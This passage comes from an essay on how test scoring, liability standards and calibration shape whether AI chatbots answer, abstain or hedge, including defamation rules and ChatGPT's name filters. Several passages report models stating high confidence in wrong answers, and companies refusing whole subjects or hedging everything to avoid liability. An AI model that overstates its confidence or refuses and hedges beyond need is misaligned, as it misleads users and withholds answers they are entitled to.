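Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose the tester wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) and is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

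In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects a developer's choices. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, they then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But when one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

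The experiment is good evidence that scoring affects which techniques look worth adopting. It does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from test scores, because the researchers did not train similar models under different scoring rules. Penalties also cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. By the paper's reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though later training can change whether it guesses.

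### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

The four models in that experiment abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even less response to penalties. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models almost never abstained, even when abstaining was the better choice on most questions. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. On a very hard exam, this improved the scores of all ten models under high penalties, but all ten still scored below zero because they often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

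The wording of the instruction can matter more than the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with an answer or with "I abstain," the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An expert witness could easily mistake the 91% abstention rate for caution about risk, when the models were mostly reacting to the suggested words.

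There is also evidence that models can respond to a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, abstained more when its confidence was low and when the instructed threshold was high. Training can also produce this behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identified a problem with a common training method that compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards. When a group of answers contains only two different rewards, the rescaling erases the size of the penalty, so the model cannot learn that some errors are worse than others. The researchers removed that step and kept very large penalties from dominating the training. As the confidence target in the question rose from 10% to 90%,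 their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore cannot rely on telling its model that errors carry a high penalty. It has to train the model to respond to the penalty or build a threshold outside the model, and it will pay for either only if errors are expensive for the company.

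### From test penalties to damages

Liability adds to the cost of a wrong answer in the same way as a test penalty. Let a correct answer be worth *V* to the company, and let a wrong one cost *C* in lost trust. A false answer also has a probability *q* of making the company pay damages *L*. Abstaining is worth zero. If the system has a probability *c* of being right, answering is worth *cV* − (1 − *c*)(*C* + *qL*) on average, so the system should answer only when

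*c* > (*C* + *qL*)/(*V* + *C* + *qL*).

With illustrative values of *V* = 1, *C* = 0.25 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 0.20 if the company never pays damages, so it gains even from answers that are almost 80% likely to be false. The threshold rises to about 0.56 if one false answer in a thousand leads to damages, and to about 0.91 if one in a hundred does.

Real damages would be much larger relative to the value of an answer, and *q* would be much smaller. If a correct answer earns the company one cent, *L* = 1,000 is only $10. But the threshold depends on the product *qL*, so if one false answer in a million costs the company $100,000, the threshold is again about 0.91. A developer may therefore become cautious even if it expects very few lawsuits.

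Assuming that abstaining costs nothing is generous, since users dislike refusals. If each refusal costs the company 0.25, the thresholds fall to 0, 0.44 and 0.89. With no liability, the company should then have its chatbot answer every question, as a model should on a test that never penalizes errors.

The formula also assumes that the company knows how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions and has a 99% chance of being right on each of 50 of them and a 50% chance on each of the rest, but is 95% confident in every answer. The table compares how much this chatbot is worth to the company with how much a well-calibrated one that can tell the two groups apart would be worth. Both answer only when their confidence is above the threshold.

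| Probability that a false answer leads to damages | Overconfident chatbot | Well-calibrated chatbot | Chatbot that refuses every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 43 | 49 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −187 | 44 | 0 |

Without liability, calibration is worth nothing to this company, because it would answer all the questions anyway. At *q* = 0.01, calibration turns a large loss into a profit. But the company can also avoid the loss by blocking the whole subject, which may cost much less than calibrating the system. It will choose calibration only if the answers it could keep giving are worth more than the cost of calibrating.

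### How each standard affects *q*

Strict liability keeps *q* high for every harmful falsehood, however careful the company was. The First Amendment largely rules out strict liability for defamation, but it is a useful comparison. Under a fault standard, *q* depends on what the company did or knew, and it can fall sharply once the company has done enough to avoid fault.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations a year, and each has a 1% chance of leading to damages of 1,000. The expected cost is 10,000. A filter that costs 3,000 would cut the accusations to 600, and a further check that costs 2,000 would cut them to 300. A strictly liable company would buy both, because its total cost would be 9,000 with the filter alone and 8,000 with both. If the company is instead liable only for negligence, and courts accept the filter as reasonable care, it doesn't pay for the 600 remaining accusations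 once it installs the filter. Its total cost is then 3,000. The further check would raise that to 5,000, so the company has no legal reason to buy it.

Negligence therefore gives the company a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it. A court with good information would require the further check, because it costs 2,000 and prevents 3,000 in damages. But the court in *Walters* had evidence from only one side.

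When the filter cuts *q* from 0.01 to zero, the company's threshold for letting the chatbot answer also falls, from 0.91 to 0.20. The company could then profit from showing accusations in which the system has only 25% confidence, unless courts treat showing such guesses as careless. A negligence standard rewards calibration only if courts decide that reasonable care includes setting a sensible threshold and testing it on the relevant kind of answer.

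Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine* that would make the drop less steep. If a model behaved much like a person committing an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A developer then couldn't be sure that a list of precautions would end the case.

A recklessness standard lowers *q* much further. Before notice, a company that honestly believes its chatbot's answers pays almost nothing for defaming public figures. After notice, *q* rises steeply, but only for the statement in the complaint. If repeating that statement carries a 50% chance of damages, its threshold is 0.998, so the company should block it. The threshold for every other accusation stays at about 0.20.

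The table compares a company's incentives under each standard. The last row covers a rule like the one in section 526 of the Restatement, which penalizes a speaker for implying more confidence than it has.

| Standard | Answering | Hedging | Warnings | Testing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Only at high confidence | Useful if readers stop taking the claim as fact | Useful for the same reason, but no excuse | Strong reason, because the company pays for errors it misses | Strong reason, even without a complaint |
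| Negligence | Cautious until care is reasonable, then freer | Useful if courts expect it | Some evidence of care | Strong reason if courts expect it | Strong reason once the company should know of the error |
| Recklessness before notice | Almost as free as with no liability | Little reason | Cheap protection | Weak reason, since results can become evidence | Little reason |
| Recklessness after notice | Block the reported falsehood | Little help with a known falsehood | Little help | Check whether the falsehood returns | Strong reason, but only for that falsehood |
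| Willful blindness | Cautious only where the company strongly suspects errors | Little reason | Little help | Reason not to cancel a revealing test, but none to plan one | Strong reason once suspicion is strong |
| Liability for overstated confidence | Free at any confidence the system conveys accurately | Strong reason to hedge doubtful answers | Specific ones help more than general ones | Strong reason, to learn how much to hedge | Fix the answer or lower the stated confidence |

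These effects on incentives are tendencies, and a developer faces several rules at once. It may not know which people a court would consider public figures, so the negligence rule for private plaintiffs can affect how it handles statements about everyone.

### The difference between abstaining and being calibrated

A penalty for falsehood gives a company a reason to check whether its confidence in an answer is above the threshold, but not to tell users how far above. With a threshold of 91%, the company can state an answer with 92% confidence as flatly as one with 99.9%. It can also avoid the penalty by refusing whole subjects or, if courts accept it, by adding "this may be wrong" to everything. Neither is calibration, and a warning on every answer does not help a user tell a good answer from a guess.

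In statistics, a *proper scoring rule* is one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a true statement counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The table applies it to a statement that has a 60% chance of being true.

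| Stated confidence | Penalty if the statement is true | Penalty if it is false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 |

An honest report has the lowest average penalty. If the true probability is *c* and the stated one is *r*, the average penalty is *c*(1 − *c*) + (*r* − *c*)². The speaker can change the first term only by learning more, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *c*. Blanket hedging therefore raises the average penalty. A system that states 50% confidence in an answer that is 99% likely to be right has an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for an honest report.

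The threshold penalty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is closely related to the Brier score, but it checks only whether confidence is above or below one value. Suppose a tester picks a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 100% and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence is above *t*. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention *t*, the average score ranks confidence reports exactly as the Brier score does. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach to train a small model to state its confidence.

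A proper scoring rule penalizes both overstated and understated confidence, but a law against overstated confidence penalizes only the first. It penalizes a chatbot that states 95% confidence when 60% is justified, but not one that states 10%. By itself, such a law would also encourage chatbots to hedge everything. Competition discourages this, because users will abandon a chatbot that calls everything doubtful if a competitor states well-supported facts plainly. Together, the law and competition reward accurate hedging as long as users can tell it from blanket hedging.

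A court would need a large sample of answers to judge calibration. If a chatbot conveyed 90% confidence in each of 100 representative answers, about 10 should be false, and 25 false answers would be strong evidence that it overstated its confidence. The court would also have to decide how much confidence an unqualified statement or the word "probably" conveys.

Requiring AI systems to state a numerical confidence level with each answer would not be enough, because if nobody checked the numbers, they would make some guesses more convincing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually stated less confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but often stated high confidence in both. One version of DeepSeek stated almost equal confidence in the two.

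Accurate hedging can help the person who reads an answer without protecting the person accused in it. A homeowner who is considering hiring Alan Pruitt might be better off reading that there is a 60% chance a court convicted him of fraud than reading that it did, but Pruitt would probably lose the job either way. People in his position usually need the system to check the claim or abstain.

### Evidence that liability changes conduct

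No study appears to have measured how a defamation standard affects the calibration of AI systems. The closest evidence concerns newspapers, medical devices, and one well-documented change to ChatGPT.

Harsh defamation law seems to suppress accurate reporting. Stanig (2015), in *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, compared local newspapers across Mexican states and found that corruption received significantly less coverage where defamation law was more repressive. Further statistical tests supported the view that the law caused the difference. PDRI-DevLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, found in *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption* (2025) that corruption coverage consistently fell after restrictive regulatory changes, such as a government appointing a new head of the media regulator, but not after changes in the law. The project covered 62 developing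 countries from 2012 to 2024, according to PDRI-DevLab's *Policy Briefs and Reports*. Both studies involve laws or governments much harsher toward the press than an American negligence rule, so they are better evidence that publishers respond to legal risk than of how strongly AI developers would respond.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of injury lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended and did not decline in other product categories. Devices the companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

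If AI developers reacted similarly, lawsuits over false accusations would delay some features involving real people and improve later versions, but would not affect coding assistants. The comparison is imperfect because patients injured by a dangerous implant know about the injury, whereas many people never learn what a chatbot has written about them. Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depended on whether the public could see reports of device failures. A public record of reported AI falsehoods might therefore strengthen deterrence even if the fault standard stayed the same.

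The clearest change an AI company has made after a legal threat is the set of filters that made ChatGPT stop mid-response at certain names, such as Brian Hood's. An Ars Technica report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, traced the block on Hood's name to mid-2023, the year he threatened to sue. TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements about him. By late 2024 the filters also blocked the names of Guido Scorza and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

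This is evidence that legal threats can change a product, but the filters made ChatGPT refuse to answer without making it better at judging when it knew something about Hood. Willison (2024) noted that they affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, and other companies could still get text with those names through OpenAI's API. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. That fits the incentive after notice, when *q* rises for one person and a block is the cheapest response. OpenAI did not explain why it blocked most of the names, so the link to complaints is partly an inference.

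Developers have made their models more accurate since 2023, but they had commercial reasons to do so. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that *Walters* or any other case deterred them.

### Lost answers, small developers and open-weight models

He and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how many useful answers are lost when a model is more cautious. If their trained model's average results applied to one set of 100 questions, it would give about 55 correct answers and 26 wrong ones at the 10% target, and about 41 correct and 10 wrong at the 90% target. At the higher target, users would get 16 fewer wrong answers but also 14 fewer correct ones. That is better for users if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, which is likely for accusations of crime and unlikely for film trivia.

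A developer may still abstain too often, because it earns only part of what an answer is worth to users. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 to society but only 1 to the developer, and damages equal the harm a falsehood causes. At *q* = 0.01, the developer's confidence threshold for answering is 0.91, but the best threshold for society is about 0.67. The developer therefore withholds answers between those thresholds, even though they would do more good than harm.

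Liability can make small developers too cautious or not cautious enough. Testing a system on accusations of crime costs about the same for ten thousand users as for ten million, so a small company pays far more per answer and may drop the feature. But a company that cannot pay a judgment has less reason to avoid one. If the damages are 1,000 and the company has only 100, its threshold at *q* = 0.01 is 0.56 instead of 0.91. Required insurance would make small companies account for the full damages but would also raise their costs. Courts could reduce the burden by requiring only checks that suit the product, such as having a homework assistant decline questions about private people's criminal records.

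The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn nothing from a deployer's answers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a similar situation among companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued its supplier, DuPont. The lawsuits exposed suppliers to costs far above what they earned from implants, and large suppliers withdrew from the market. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own polymer research did not. Open-weight developers might likewise stop releasing new models if they had to pay for every deployer's falsehoods. Unlike the polymer suppliers, they cannot cut off deployers who already have a copy.

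Making only deployers liable would protect open-weight developers but weaken their reason to invest in accuracy. In the economic model by De Chiara and colleagues, users cannot see how much a developer has invested, so only liability gives the developer a reason to invest. Developer liability becomes more attractive as the technology gets accurate enough to work without human checking. In the model, the developer may also invest less in preventing errors if people become better at catching them.

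It seems sensible to divide the duties by what each company controls. A deployer chooses which questions its product answers and how confident the model must be before answering, so it should test that confidence threshold on the kind of question its product answers. A threshold that Moon tuned on one set of trivia questions, for example, did worse on another set, at a 75% target, than offering the model the words "I abstain." An open-weight developer could reasonably owe deployers honest information about where the model's confidence is unreliable, and it would be at fault if it concealed a weakness its own tests had found.
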